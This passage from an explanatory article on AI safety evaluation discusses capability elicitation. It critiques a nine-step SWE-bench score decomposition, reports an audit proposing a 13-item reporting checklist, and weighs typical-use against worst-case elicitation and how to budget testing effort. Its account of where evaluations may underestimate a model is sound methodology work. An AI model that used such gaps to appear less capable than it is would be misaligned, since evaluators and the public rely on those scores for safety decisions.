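To illustrate how the effects could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor trace a fall in a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps, such as using a weaker model, simplifying the scaffold and removing tools. This is a weak basis for estimating an elicitation gap because only three of the steps come from direct comparisons on that test, and each of those also involves a change of model. The other six are estimated from other comparisons.

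The audit did not repeat any of the studies with better models or settings, so it can't show how many would have reached a different conclusion. It also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones. The researchers propose a 13-item checklist for authors that includes the exact model version, the date of testing, reasoning settings and tools. These details would at least let a safety tester see whether a reported failure is evidence about a current model, and under what conditions.

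### When maximum elicitation is the wrong target

The highest score testers can get may be much better than the performance ordinary users will see, because few users will spend weeks building a scaffold or generate a hundred answers to each question. A hospital that relied on a specialist team's score could trust the model too much.

The International Network advises evaluators to elicit abilities at a level that suits their question, which is not always the upper limit. Even a test of typical performance needs some elicitation, because a formatting fault that real users would quickly fix can make the model look worse than it is in practice. For a danger threshold, the relevant person is the most capable attacker the safety claim covers, however unlike the average user. Publishing the scores for typical use and for the most capable attacker, with the effort behind each, would stop readers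 from treating one as the other.

Thorough elicitation leaves less time to test other kinds of task. If a team has 12 engineer-weeks and spends three on each model's scaffold, it can test four models on one kind of task. With one week per model for each kind of task, it could test the same four models on three kinds and might learn more about overall risk. Even a perfectly elicited score in cybersecurity is no evidence about biology. The International Network says it is still an open question which steps evaluators with limited resources should prioritize.

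Testers can stop trying to raise a model's score once it passes the threshold, since a higher score wouldn't change the decision. They can also do less for a model that scores far below the threshold and barely improves when they try harder, provided they have ruled out refusals and missing tools as causes of the low score. That leaves more time for models near the threshold and for those whose scores are still rising quickly.
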